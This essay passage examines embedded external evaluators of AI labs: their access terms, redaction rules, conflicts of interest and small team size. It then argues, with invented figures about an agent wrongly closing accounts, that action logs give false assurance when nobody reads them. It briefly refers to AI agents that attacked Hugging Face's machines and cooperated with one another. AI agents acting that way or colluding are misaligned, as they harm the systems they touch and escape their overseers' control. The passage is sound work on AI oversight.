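- Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, November 2026: six people work inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

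In October 2026 METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and simulation tools. The proposal is quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article critical of OpenAI from a magazine whose parent organisation has sued the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its November agreement with METR is narrower than this standard.

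The Hugging Face investigation is good evidence for METR's proposal. The investigators' results improved each time they got more data, and most of the questions they couldn't answer required the model itself or information about its training. Employee-level access would also let them search for records instead of relying on those selected for them. Such access raises legitimate concerns about trade secrets and customers' data, but narrow redactions handle those better than a general veto, as long as the investigators can say what kind of information is missing and whether it affects their conclusions.

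Mother Jones reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's investigators may speak to. Apollo also can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Investigators also have their own reasons to be cautious. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Money can create a stronger conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators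 argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

A small team can have full access and still lack the time to check everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up. Their findings may be sound for the areas they reach, but they don't show that the rest is fine.

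### False assurance

Krell's objection also applies to logs. A manager may take more risk because the harness records everything, for example by no longer requiring approval or by giving the agent access to refunds, even though nobody has time to read the log.

If a manager relaxes the approval rule because the agent keeps a log, the harm depends on whether staff can reverse the agent's mistakes. Suppose that without a log, the agent wrongly closes ten accounts and sends ten mistaken e-mails a year, and that with a log and the relaxed rule, both figures triple to thirty. If staff review the log and reopen 80% of the wrongly closed accounts, six stay closed, which is fewer than before, but they can't recall any of the thirty e-mails. If nobody reviews the log, all thirty accounts stay closed too, and the company is worse off on both counts than without a log.

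These invented numbers show why having a log is a poor reason to relax approval for irreversible actions. They are not a good reason to stop keeping the log, because a company can start reading a neglected log later but can't recreate a missing one. If OpenAI had kept no transcripts, Hugging Face could still have repaired its machines, but outsiders would have had little chance of learning why the agents attacked or how they had cooperated.

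The company can reduce false assurance by reporting how much of the log people have examined. The manager can learn almost nothing about the risk from the statement "We log every action." She would have a good reason to keep the approval rule if she read that staff had reviewed 20 of 200 runs, found two with wrongly closed accounts and caught 12 of 40 planted mistakes.
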